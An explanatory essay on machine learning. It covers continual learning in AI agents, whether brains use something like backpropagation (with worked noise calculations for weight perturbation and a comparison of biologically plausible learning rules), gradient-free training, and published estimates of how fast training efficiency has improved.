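A model that works out in a prompt how a firm's billing system behaves won't know it the next morning, whereas an employee would. Continual learning means continuing to learn after training ends, without losing what one already knows. Developers mainly imitate it by saving notes for the model to read later or by training the lesson into its parameters.

Taking notes works well for AI agents learning new games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tests its guesses about a game with short bursts of moves. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files, which it can still read after its context window (the text a model can take in at once) fills up. It scored 75.56 on a public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 without training any parameters on the test games. The winner of an early contest in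 August 2025 trained a small network to predict which actions would change the screen, and scored 12.58 percent. The games and models were different, so only part of the improvement comes from taking notes.

However, a model that relies on notes has to find the right one and process it again each time, and some expertise is hard to write down. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel gives the example of a senior researcher whose students pick up a way of thinking by talking with the researcher and looking at their code.

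It is surprisingly difficult to teach a model something by training it on a single text. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) trained a model on a short passage and then asked it questions without showing it the passage again. Accuracy rose only from 32.7 to 33.5 percent. It reached 47 percent when the model had learned to write out what a passage implied and was trained on those statements as well. A model needs to be told something only once if the text is still in its prompt, as with Huszár's rule about verbs, but training on the same text alone teaches it little.

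The other danger is that a model forgets, because new lessons change parameters that also hold old knowledge. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues measured this in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). After ordinary training on new facts, a model's score on an older set of questions fell by 89 percent. When they instead used a model with a large bank of memory slots and changed only the slots most specific to the new facts, it learned just as much and its score on the old questions fell by only 11 percent. This suggests that forgetting comes partly from how developers store new lessons and isn't an unavoidable result of gradient descent. But the experiment tested isolated facts, which are much easier to learn than a job.

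Gradient descent doesn't always need a huge amount of data. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from random parameters in an hour and a half, using only about a thousand puzzles from the first ARC test. The network also trained on the worked examples in the test puzzles, but not on the answers it had to predict, so it could adapt to each puzzle. It solved 44 percent of the test puzzles, more than many large language models, but only 7 percent on the harder second test. People usually solve a puzzle from the first test in about 30 seconds.

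### Do models generalize worse than people?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the main problem is more fundamental than memory. He told Patel in a November 2025 interview that models "just generalize dramatically worse than people" (*Ilya Sutskever*). He compared them to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every technique. He thinks a second student, who practices for 100 hours and also does well, is likely to have the better career. In his view, models resemble the first student because companies train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more. That would explain why a model can do well on hard tests but introduce a second bug when asked to fix the first, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

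Sutskever accepts that evolution gave people a head start in sight and movement, and says this may help explain why teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours. But people also learn mathematics and programming reliably, which our ancestors did not do, so he concludes that people probably have a better way of learning in general. Part of this advantage may be an inner sense of how well they are doing, which lets a learner driver correct mistakes without waiting for a teacher's feedback.

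A new skill can rely on older knowledge, which weakens the argument from recent skills. Nobody evolved to play platform games, yet people became eleven times slower at one when Dubey and colleagues hid the cues that connected it to the ordinary world. Mathematics may similarly depend on older abilities with number and space, and on years of school. The game experiment also casts doubt on a claim in *ARC-AGI-3* that human reasoning, unlike that of AI, isn't tied to knowledge of the subject.

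Sutskever was also speaking ten months before Astra's results, in which a model learned dozens of private games in fewer moves than the median person. That should not have happened if models generalized dramatically worse than people at everything. He could answer that companies choose training tasks with tests in mind, which he already suspected in 2025, and that games give clear feedback and end within minutes. His claim now seems too strong for short tasks like these, but it remains plausible for work that takes months, requires judgment, and has no clear score and few examples to learn from.

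He wants to build a system that learns like a very able 15-year-old, who knows little at first but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Patel pointed out that if this worked, copies of the system could learn every job in the economy at the same time and merge what they had learned. A single model could then do all those jobs, even if no AI ever improved its own design.

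## Is the brain's learning rule better or worse than backpropagation?

Sutskever thinks people probably have a better way of learning than AI does, while Hinton concluded in 2023 that backpropagation is probably better than whatever the brain uses. Neuroscientists can't compare the two directly, because nobody knows what rule changes the brain's synapses. Researchers have instead calculated how much a learner gains from backpropagation and built artificial networks that learn by rules a brain could plausibly use.

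### What a gradient costs

Backpropagation finds the slope for every parameter using about as much computation as two extra forward passes, whether the network has 100 parameters or 70 billion.

A learner could avoid the backward pass by nudging every parameter at once by a small random amount, checking whether the loss went up or down, and adjusting all the parameters accordingly. This method, called weight perturbation, looks like something a brain could do, since synapses are already noisy and a chemical such as dopamine could signal to all of them whether the last attempt went well. But the method adjusts every parameter using the same number, the change in loss, and for any one parameter, nearly all of that change comes from the nudges to the others.

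A short calculation shows how bad this gets. Call the true slopes g₁ to gₙ, and draw an independent random number v for each parameter from a bell curve with average 0 and variance 1. A tiny nudge in that direction reveals the slope along it, s, which gives an estimate for each parameter:

s = g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + … + gₙvₙ

estimate of gᵢ = s × vᵢ

The estimate is right on average, because the terms from other parameters cancel over many draws. To find its typical error, turn the axes so that the whole gradient lies along the first one, and measure in units that make its length 1. The random numbers look the same from every angle, so nothing else changes, and s is now just v₁. Along the first axis the estimate is v₁², which has an average of 1 and a variance of 2. Along each of the other n − 1 axes it is v₁ times an unrelated random number, which has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The variances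 add up to n + 1, and averaging over N random directions divides the total by N:

squared error ÷ squared length of the gradient = (n + 1) ÷ N

Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, derive the same factor for a matrix of weights. The table applies it to two networks, assuming each direction takes two runs of the network.

| | 100 parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error from one direction, compared with the gradient | 10 times as long | 265,000 times as long |
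| Directions needed to make the error only as long as the gradient | 101 | 70 billion |
| Forward passes for those directions | 202 | 140 billion |
| Backpropagation's total cost, in forward passes | 3 | 3 |

This is the best technical argument for backpropagation, though the gap is somewhat smaller than it implies. Errors can average out over many small noisy training steps, if there is time for the extra steps. The formula also treats all directions alike, but if only a few directions affect the loss much, errors in the others do little harm.

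Perturbing the units instead of their connections helps too. A layer in which 1,000 units feed 1,000 others has a million weights but only 1,000 receiving units, so the noise factor falls about a thousandfold. Ren, Kornblith and colleagues, including Hinton, developed this method in *Scaling Forward Gradient With Local Losses* (2022). Each connection changes in proportion to the signal it carried, the random change in the receiving unit and the resulting change in reward. They also split the network into modules with separate goals, so that each signal guided fewer units. The method matched backpropagation on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two sets of tiny images, but not on ImageNet, which requires sorting photographs into 1,000 categories.

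A brain with only one shared reward signal would struggle to learn. It has about 86 billion neurons, and a person lives for about two billion seconds. If all the neurons were randomly perturbed once per second, a lifetime of results would yield just one estimate of the gradient, with an error more than six times as large as the gradient itself. Dividing the brain into modules would help, but synapses probably still get more specific information about errors than a general signal that things went well or badly.

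### Why neuroscientists had doubts

Backpropagation would supply that information, but for decades most neuroscientists thought the brain couldn't do it. In backpropagation, when a signal passes from unit A to unit B, the error later travels back from B to A, multiplied by the strength of the same connection. A synapse transmits in only one direction, so the brain would need a separate return path of equal strength, and would have to keep the two equal as both changed.

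Another objection to backpropagation in the brain is that a neuron has only one output for signalling both its activity and its error. In an artificial network, the computer stores each unit's activity until its error arrives, but brains don't obviously stop to learn after each thing they perceive. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) adds that backpropagation requires coordination across the whole network and communication over long distances.

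Another objection to the idea that the brain uses backpropagation, that neurons communicate in all-or-nothing pulses called spikes, now looks weak. Backpropagation depends on how much a unit's output would change if its input changed slightly, and a spike usually wouldn't change at all. But programmers can substitute a smooth curve for the spike's abrupt jump when they calculate this change. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026), a survey of learning rules, reports that a spiking network with 65 million parameters trained this way classified 85.65 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly. The training still used backpropagation, so the result doesn't show how a brain would get its error signals.

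The cortex has many connections running from later stages of processing back to earlier ones. *Backpropagation and the Brain* (2020), by Timothy Lillicrap, Hinton and colleagues, proposes that these connections change how active the earlier neurons are, and that the change serves as the error signal. Suppose a neuron fires ten times a second when a child sees an animal, and twelve times a second once somebody has said what the animal is. Because the difference is +2, the neuron's synapses would adjust so that it fires more next time. No neuron has to send an error as a separate message, and each synapse needs only the information available at that synapse.

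Equilibrium propagation shows that learning from such differences can work at small scale. The network first settles on an answer, then settles again while something nudges its output toward the correct one. Each connection changes according to the difference between the two settled states. Al Mubasher and Awad list an error rate of 11.7 percent on CIFAR-10, within about 0.6 percentage points of backpropagation.

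Lillicrap and colleagues also argue that evolution "would favour getting as close as possible to computing the gradients" (quoted in Yuan, 2020, *New Hinton Nature Paper Revisits Backpropagation*). That makes a gradient-like rule more plausible, but evolution can only favor rules that cells can carry out. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* presents a recent model meant to show that cells could carry out such a rule. The model uses neurons with realistic internal dynamics and learns continuously, without separate phases. Its feedback can be made weaker or stronger. With weak feedback, it learns much as backpropagation does, while strong feedback pushes the neurons toward a target before the synapses adjust. The brain's rule might therefore resemble backpropagation more or less closely, depending on how strongly feedback affects its neurons.

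### Rules that a brain could use

Feedback alignment sends errors back through connections with fixed random strengths, rather than strengths that match the forward connections. As the network trains, the forward connections gradually change until they roughly agree with the random ones. The resulting steps don't point exactly down the slope, but the network still learns because any small step within 90 degrees of that direction lowers the loss.

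Feedback alignment, which sends errors back through fixed random connections, does well on small images but badly on large problems. Ren and colleagues cite error rates of more than 90 percent on ImageNet. Later versions nearly closed the gap with backpropagation by letting the return connections learn to match the forward ones. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, a standard network of about 25 million parameters, one of these versions, Weight Mirror, had an error rate of 23.4 percent, compared with 22.9 percent for backpropagation. Backpropagation's need for matching weights therefore no longer seems a strong reason to think a brain couldn't follow gradients. But the improved versions work by getting closer to backpropagation, so they are poor evidence that a very different rule would do as well.

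Predictive coding uses a different arrangement, in which each layer tries to predict the activity of the next and separate neurons register how far off the prediction was. Learning from one example takes three steps:

1. Fix the input at what the network perceives and the output at the correct answer.
2. Let the activity of the units in between shift until the sum of all the squared prediction errors stops falling.
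3. Change each connection in proportion to the activity at one end and the remaining error at the other.

In predictive coding, every step uses only information from neighboring neurons. In certain limits, its weight changes equal those of backpropagation, but calculating them this way takes about 100 times as much compute. Predictive coding has matched backpropagation with small networks on CIFAR-10, and has come close with networks of about 15 layers on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of the ImageNet photograph test.

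Hinton has long proposed ways the brain might learn. In a talk recounted by Quanta Magazine (2021), he said that when he told his family he had finally worked out how the brain does it, his daughter replied, "Oh, Daddy, not again." Forward-forward, his 2022 proposal, replaces backpropagation's backward pass with a second forward pass. One pass uses a real example, such as a picture of a 7 labeled "7", and the other uses a false one, such as the same picture labeled "4". Each layer adjusts its own connections to become more active for the real example and less active for the false one. To classify a new picture, the network runs it with every label and outputs the label that produces the most activity. No error passes between layers, so the method suits analog chips.

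In 2025, an improved version of forward-forward became the first to train successfully on ImageNet, but the results were poor. The table lists the largest tests that Al Mubasher and Awad found for several learning rules.

| Rule | Largest test | Result | With backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight Mirror | ImageNet | 23.4% error | 22.9% error |
| Forward-forward | ImageNet | 73.8% error | 23.8% error |
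| Predictive coding | Tiny ImageNet | Close to backpropagation | |
| Dendritic localized learning | Small part of ImageNet | Competitive | |
| Equilibrium propagation | Reduced-size ImageNet | No accuracy given | |

Dendritic localized learning, a 2025 rule modeled on the branches through which neurons receive signals, has trained small transformers. But Al Mubasher and Awad found no strictly local rule, meaning one that sends no error signal back through the network, that had matched backpropagation on the full ImageNet test or on a language model like GPT. Hardware may be part of the reason, because today's chips are much better at the large, regular multiplications that backpropagation uses than at scattered local updates. This puts a brain-like rule at a disadvantage regardless of how well it learns.

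### Prospective configuration

Approximating backpropagation may be the wrong goal. In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (2024), Song, Millidge and colleagues argue that predictive coding works better if it doesn't imitate backpropagation. In what they call "prospective configuration", neurons first settle into the activity they should have after learning, and then the synapses change to make that activity permanent.

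In their example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because it has hurt its ear. It should stop expecting the sound and keep expecting the smell. A network can represent this with one input (the river), one hidden unit and two outputs (sound and smell), where every connection has a strength of 1. Both expectations start at 1, and the correct values are now 0 for sound and 1 for smell. The learning rate is 0.2.

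Backpropagation sends back the error in the sound, −1. The connections from the river to the hidden unit and from the hidden unit to the sound both fall to 0.8, so the expectation of sound falls to 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. But the smell also depends on the hidden unit, so the expectation of salmon falls from 1 to 0.8, although the original expectation was correct.

With prospective configuration, the hidden unit first moves from 1 to 0.67, which minimizes the squared errors. At that value the predicted smell is too weak, so an error appears there as well, and the network strengthens the connection to the smell while weakening the other two. The expectation of sound falls to 0.85 and that of salmon only to 0.97. This corrects the sound less than backpropagation does, but it reduces the side effect on salmon by a larger proportion. For each unit of correction to the sound, the expectation of salmon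 falls by 0.56 units under backpropagation and 0.17 under prospective configuration.

Song and colleagues then compared the two rules on tasks chosen to resemble an animal's circumstances, tuning the learning rate separately for each rule. Most tests used FashionMNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing in ten categories, and a network with 32 units in each hidden layer and fewer than 30,000 connections. Prospective configuration learned faster when the network had to update after every picture instead of averaging over a batch. It also did better with few examples per category, when some category labels kept changing, and when training alternated between two sets of categories, where it forgot less of one set while learning the other. In networks of up to 15 layers, its advantage over backpropagation increased with depth.

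The researchers also reported an advantage for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and for small networks on three simple control problems: balancing a pole on a cart, driving an underpowered car up a hill and swinging up a jointed arm.

Some of the evidence comes from an experiment in which people moved a stick toward a target while a force pushed it one way on a blue background and the opposite way on a red one. Later they felt the "blue" push on a red background, and this changed how they moved the next time they saw blue, as if the push had reminded them of the blue situation. A small predictive coding network reproduced the effect, but backpropagation could not, because it left the connections from the inactive "blue" unit unchanged. The result is suggestive, but the model had only a handful of connections, and the researchers fitted its settings to the data. A brain could also produce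 the effect by recalling the blue situation first and then learning by something close to backpropagation.

These results are a good reason to doubt that backpropagation is the better rule under all conditions, but they are much weaker evidence about large models. Song and colleagues counted how many examples each rule needed. That count leaves out the roughly 60 rounds of adjusting the units' activity that prospective configuration usually took before each change to the weights. Analog hardware might do this quickly because a physical circuit can settle by itself, but a digital chip has to calculate each round. Song and colleagues also avoided large networks on FashionMNIST because those exceed 95 percent accuracy whichever rule trains them. On that task, at least, the choice of rule seems unimportant for large networks, and language models are already very large.

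### Training without gradients

Engineers have taken random perturbation much further than the simple formula suggests. Evolution strategies, a family of methods from the 1970s, make many copies of a network with different random changes, score each copy, and move the original toward the changes that scored well. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, made this more than a hundred times faster for models with billions of parameters. Their method, EGGROLL, builds each random change to a matrix of weights from one random column and one random row. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a copy needs 8,192 random numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that for a matrix of this size, the shortcut adds only 0.098 percent to the squared error.

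Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to pretrain a small six-layer language model that predicted text one character at a time. With 1,048,576 random changes per step, its loss reached 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a transformer trained by backpropagation on the same amount of data per step. But EGGROLL used about 180 times as many GPU-hours, and the transformer was trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam, which developers normally prefer for language models. Both results are also far worse than a modern model's. A loss of 2.00 nats per token is less than 1 bit per byte.

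The noise formula helps explain why so many copies were necessary. A network of that shape has perhaps five million parameters, so a million random directions bring the noise factor down to about five. Training went much worse with only two copies per step. Nobody could run enough copies to keep the same ratio for a model with 70 billion parameters.

Gradient-free methods do far better when the model is already pretrained. Sarkar and colleagues used their method, EGGROLL, to train a pretrained model with 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 12 hours on 32 GPUs. Its score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 13 to 30 percent. On a model half that size, EGGROLL beat GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that uses backpropagation, with the same hardware and training time. Kaya and Hashemi later cut the number of runs per random direction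 from two to one. In fourteen comparisons with EGGROLL at equal training time, their version was clearly better in eleven and clearly worse in none.

The formula predicts that with 14 billion parameters and only thousands of copies, the noise should be much larger than the signal. The most likely explanation for why random perturbation works anyway is that a pretrained model needs only a small change, in relatively few directions that matter. Backpropagation also loses some of its advantage in reinforcement learning. It can calculate exactly how each parameter affected the probability of an answer, but a grade of right or wrong for a whole page of reasoning provides little information. Random perturbation is now a serious option for this later stage of training, but using it for pretraining still takes a very large amount of compute.

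### Would the answer change a forecast?

None of this evidence reveals which rule the brain uses. The table sets out what each possibility would imply.

| The brain's rule | Why people need so little data | What AI could gain from neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Approximates backpropagation | Something other than the rule | Built-in structure, goals or ways of exploring |
| Better in general | Partly the rule | A better rule, if digital chips can run it cheaply |
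| Worse in general | Something that more than makes up for the rule | That advantage, combined with backpropagation |
| Better for scarce or changing experience | Partly the rule | Better learning on the job, but little help with pretraining |

In 2018, some people who forecast AI thought the answer to this question ought to change their estimates of when human-level AI would arrive. Their argument started from the fact that people still beat deep learning at a great many tasks. If the brain uses backpropagation, then evolution and engineers arrived at the same solution, so the remaining work is mostly engineering and human-level AI is fairly close. If evolution could have produced backpropagation but arrived at something that works better, AI is missing an important idea and will take longer. If cells could never have carried out backpropagation, evolution could not have selected it, so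 the comparison provides little evidence.

Transformers are far more compute-efficient than LSTMs, although both learn by backpropagation, so efficiency doesn't depend only on the learning rule. This weakens the optimistic half of the argument, which assumes that the rule is the hard part. If brains also use backpropagation, something else must explain why children need so little text, and that might be just as hard to find. Someone who had hoped a better rule would close the data gap should, if anything, forecast a later date after learning that the brain uses backpropagation.

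The pessimistic argument assumes that AI needs whatever the brain has. That was a reasonable guess in 2018, when there was little other evidence. Since then, models trained by backpropagation have learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the median person. A missing idea can delay only the abilities that depend on it. The researcher Steven Byrnes expects the most capable AI to run on brain-like algorithms. On that view, evidence that the brain has a better learning rule than backpropagation makes both a long wait and a sudden jump more likely.

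Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a 50 percent chance that AI will do most paid work by some date. On the 2018 argument, the chance that the brain uses backpropagation might be 80 percent if AI will meet that date and only 30 percent if it won't. Learning that the brain does use backpropagation would then raise the forecast to 73 percent. If the two chances are closer to 60 and 50 percent, the forecast rises only to 55 percent. The smaller increase seems closer to the truth today, because forecasters can measure directly what backpropagation achieves instead of guessing from biology.

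The question may also never have a clear answer, because the brain could use both backpropagation and prospective configuration. Song and colleagues note that if activity and synapses change at the same time, a predictive coding network begins by making the same changes as backpropagation and moves toward prospective configuration as it settles.

The answer matters most for forecasts of work in which experience arrives one case at a time and the lessons have to last. Song and colleagues found an advantage under similar conditions, and training current models on new lessons still tends to damage old ones. Even for this kind of work, demonstrating a better learning rule in an AI system should affect forecasts more than a discovery about neurons. If a rule let a large language model reach the same loss on a tenth of the text, forecasts should change whether or not any brain uses it.

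## How fast is training becoming more efficient, and why?

Developers have made training far more efficient over the past decade without replacing backpropagation. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls every year, but published estimates of the yearly gain range from less than twofold to about sixtyfold. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modelled how AI might speed up its own development and found that existing estimates disagreed more about the yearly gain than about any of the model's other inputs.

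Researchers also disagree about the cause. The gains could come from better architectures, better training text, or a few old inventions that help more as developers use more compute.

### Adding time to the scaling law

The usual baseline is an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 whose loss on standard collections of text was known, along with each model's size, amount of training text and publication date. They then added time to the Chinchilla scaling law. In slightly simplified notation, their formula is

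L = E + A/(N × g^t)^a + B/(D × h^t)^b

where t is the number of years since a reference date. Each year, better methods multiply the useful size of a model by g and the useful amount of text by h. A model trained a year after the reference date gets a loss that would have taken g times as many parameters and h times as many tokens with the old methods. Training compute is about 6ND, so the yearly gain in compute efficiency is g × h.

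Suppose g is 1.41 and h is 2. Efficiency then rises 2.8-fold a year, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every eight months, because 2^(12/8) is 2.8.

That is close to what the researchers found. Their central estimate of the halving time was 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, which means a yearly gain of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. They tried about 90 versions of the formula, and the ten that best predicted models left out of the fit gave a median of 7.8 months. Epoch AI has since recalculated the interval with updated data and now puts the yearly gain between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

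Growth in compute contributed more than better methods did. If the trend held from 2014 to 2023, better methods were worth a 22,000-fold increase in compute (roughly 14 doublings), while actual compute grew about a million-fold (roughly 20 doublings). Ho and colleagues also split the improvement in predictions between the two causes, averaging over the orders in which they could be added, and attributed 60 to 95 percent to compute. In their comparison of GPT-3 with a network from 2012, extra parameters and text account for 81 percent of the improvement.

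The 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation. No comparison in the data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold, and such a comparison would be hard to make because nobody in 2014 trained a language model with anything close to the compute used in 2023.

### Leading models and catching up

Loss on old collections of text is a weak measure of ability in mathematics or programming. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 38 benchmarks and 179 models into one scale of ability, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. To estimate how much ability rises with compute when methods stay the same, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models. On average, ability rose by 0.168 units each time compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). Among leading models, ability at a fixed amount of compute rose by about 0.297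 units a year. Dividing the second number by the first gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of about 6 each year.

The result depends heavily on the choice of model family. Using only Llama 2 gives an estimate of a fourfold gain, compared with twentyfold for Llama 3.1, and the full range is from no gain to fiftyfold. The central estimate rose to ninefold when the researchers tracked the models with the best methods for their compute instead of the most capable models.

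Catching up with an existing model is different from advancing the frontier. To estimate catch-up progress, Aaron Scher looked at models released from 2023 to 2025 and measured how quickly the least compute used so far to reach a given level of ability fell. The median across ability levels was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average was close to 60-fold. Epoch AI reports that Scher's best guess is 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

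Catching up should be faster than advancing the frontier, since followers can distill a leading model, and the compute used for that larger model usually isn't counted. Followers also know that the goal is reachable, and they may learn how the leader reached it. None of this helps the leading developer go further. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled, while Scher included them because anyone trying to catch up can use distillation.

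Catch-up estimates are also sensitive to individual models. xAI's Grok 4 used a lot of training compute for its level of ability. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month later, performed similarly and used about a fifth as much. An estimate based only on these two models would be a fivefold gain every month, or a 244-million-fold gain every year.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of running models on benchmarks by multiplying the tokens each model used by the price per token. Among the best-value models, the cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year from April 2024 to November 2025. Some of that came from cheaper chips and stronger competition. The researchers tried to exclude both by looking only at open models, which any company can host, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices, which left a fall of about threefold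 a year.

| Estimate | What gets cheaper | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Training to a given loss, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 1.8–6.3× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training to a given ability, most capable models | 6× | 1–50× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training to a given ability, most efficient models | 9× | 3–40× |
| Scher | Catching up with an existing ability | 16–60× | 2–200× |
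| *The Price of Progress* | Running a model at a given score | 3× | Not given |

The two figures near 3 don't confirm each other, because one concerns training and the other concerns use. A small distilled model can be much cheaper to run even if nobody has found a better way to train a large one.

### When good methods and big budgets go together

All these estimates are based on models that companies chose to build, and those choices can bias the results. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the formula with the time term assumes every developer has equally good methods in a given year. But some developers have better methods than others, and each decides how much text and compute to use after seeing how well its methods work in small tests.

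The error could go in either direction. If developers with the best methods also use the most text, a fit attributes some of the methods' gains to the text and underestimates progress. If good methods let a developer succeed with less text, the fit overestimates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45 percent a year was estimated as 16.5 percent in the first case and 93 percent in the second. The size of the error depends on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

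The published rate may be too high, because the fit to historical models gave a scaling-law exponent b of about 0.04, while experiments that hold methods fixed give about 0.37. Ten times as much text removes 57 percent of the data penalty with the experimental value but only 9 percent with the fitted value, so the fit attributes most of the improvement to the passage of time. The rate of progress in using data equals the yearly fall in the penalty divided by b, so a b that is nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high. If the same error affected the whole estimate, the halving time would be six years instead of eight months.

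Whitfill calls this a first pass, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had attributed the difference to the sizes of the models in their data. A halving time of six years also seems hard to reconcile with direct comparisons between models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scored much higher on MMLU, and Epoch AI calculates that this implies an efficiency gain of two- to fivefold a year.

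Anson Ho, the lead author of both the 2024 estimate and the Rosetta Stone paper, conceded in Epoch AI's review of the evidence that Whitfill's objection might be devastating. His best guess was still a tenfold gain in efficiency a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, once post-training is included. He also noticed that this guess seems odd given how similar the designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, look. Both are transformers, and they came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain implies a nearly million-fold difference between them.

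### What accounts for the 22,000-fold gain?

Experiments avoid the bias because researchers, not market conditions, decide how much compute each method gets. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small modern transformer, replaced one innovation at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. They tested activation functions (which determine a unit's output from its input), ways of encoding word order, normalization (which keeps signals within a steady range), learning-rate schedules and optimizers.

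Most of these innovations saved less than half the compute. Newer learning-rate schedules made almost no difference, while normalization and the choice of optimizer helped most. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from an LSTM, predicts that the modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but it was only 7.9 times as efficient. The gains overlap, perhaps because several innovations solve the same problem, so multiplying gains from separate papers will overstate the total.

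Other studies suggest gains of about twofold from the mixture-of-experts design, threefold from better datasets and 1.6-fold from better tokenizers. With these included, the explained gain totals about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

The researchers found most of the missing gain by increasing compute. They trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, from 1.6 million parameters up to 29 million for the transformers, and compared how quickly loss fell. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolated to the compute developers typically used in 2017, when the transformer appeared, the gap is about 77-fold.

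Correcting the Kaplan scaling rule also matters more at large scale. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models and little into more text. The Chinchilla study found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. In small training runs the two rules lead to nearly the same choices, which helps explain why the mistake lasted until 2022.

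Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated all their results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable 2023 model. The table shows the extrapolated gains. Its last column converts each gain into doublings, which can be added, whereas the gains themselves have to be multiplied.

| Source of gain, 2012–2023 | Gain | Share of the 22,000-fold total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 59% |
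| Better balance of parameters and text | 3.7× | 13% |
| Innovations that help equally at every scale | 2.6× | 10% |
| Unexplained | 6.5× | 19% |

The experiments therefore account for a 3,360-fold gain, or about four-fifths of the doublings. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of that share.

For small training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, however, the same decade of innovation may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement Moore's law would give in that time. Most of the measured gain went to developers who could afford large training runs.

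This creates a problem for any yearly rate of efficiency growth. If developers kept training one kind of mixture-of-experts transformer and changed only the compute, increasing it 4.1-fold a year, efficiency would appear to rise 63 percent a year compared with an LSTM, but would stay at twice that of an ordinary transformer. A forecaster who adds the 63 percent to the growth in compute counts some of that growth as invention. This error matters a great deal if compute stops growing, because the apparent efficiency gains would stop too.

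Ho and colleagues assumed in their formula that the transformer lowered loss by a fixed proportion, and they estimated that it brought only a 7.2-fold gain. If its advantage instead grew with compute, that growth would probably have shown up in their fit as general progress over time.

The 352-fold figure is uncertain. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate extends a fitted line across about five further orders of magnitude, and a small error in the slope would cause a large error in the estimate. An earlier summary of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* put the total at 6,930-fold, about twice the revised total. Few researchers have tuned LSTMs at scale, and better settings might narrow the gap. The broad finding looks more reliable than the exact figure, because the two scale-dependent changes still provided most of the explained gain when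 the researchers varied the difference in slopes by 25 percent either way.

### Yearly recipes and yearly datasets

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports experiments on training data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not run. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a public text dataset and a published recipe for building and training a model. The recipes cover architecture, optimizer and settings, and range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model. Patel and Han trained models with combinations of recipes and datasets from different years, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is enough to train a model of about 300 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter.

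They compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. They couldn't use loss because a model usually predicts text best when the text resembles what it trained on, so any choice of test text would have favored one of the datasets.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP of training compute, six years of better data raised compute efficiency 12.0-fold, and six years of better training recipes raised it 3.7-fold. The two gains were nearly independent, so new recipes did not need new data to work. Adding a fixed contribution from each recipe to a fixed contribution from each dataset explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. If the gains multiply, the total is 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, and about two-thirds of the doublings in efficiency came from data.

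The 2019 dataset held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb, from 2025, draws on much more of the web, and its makers trained a classifier to select text likely to improve a model's performance. If they measured performance with tests like the ones Patel and Han used, part of the 12-fold gain may come from text that more closely matches the test questions rather than text that is better for every purpose.

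This result and the finding that the transformer accounts for most progress can both be right. Patel and Han's comparison starts in 2019, when GPT-2 was already a transformer, so it excludes the decade's largest architectural change. They also measured test scores, which depend heavily on a model's training data, while the 22,000-fold estimate is based on loss. Data may have driven the gains in answering questions since 2019 even if the transformer drove the gains in predicting text since 2012.

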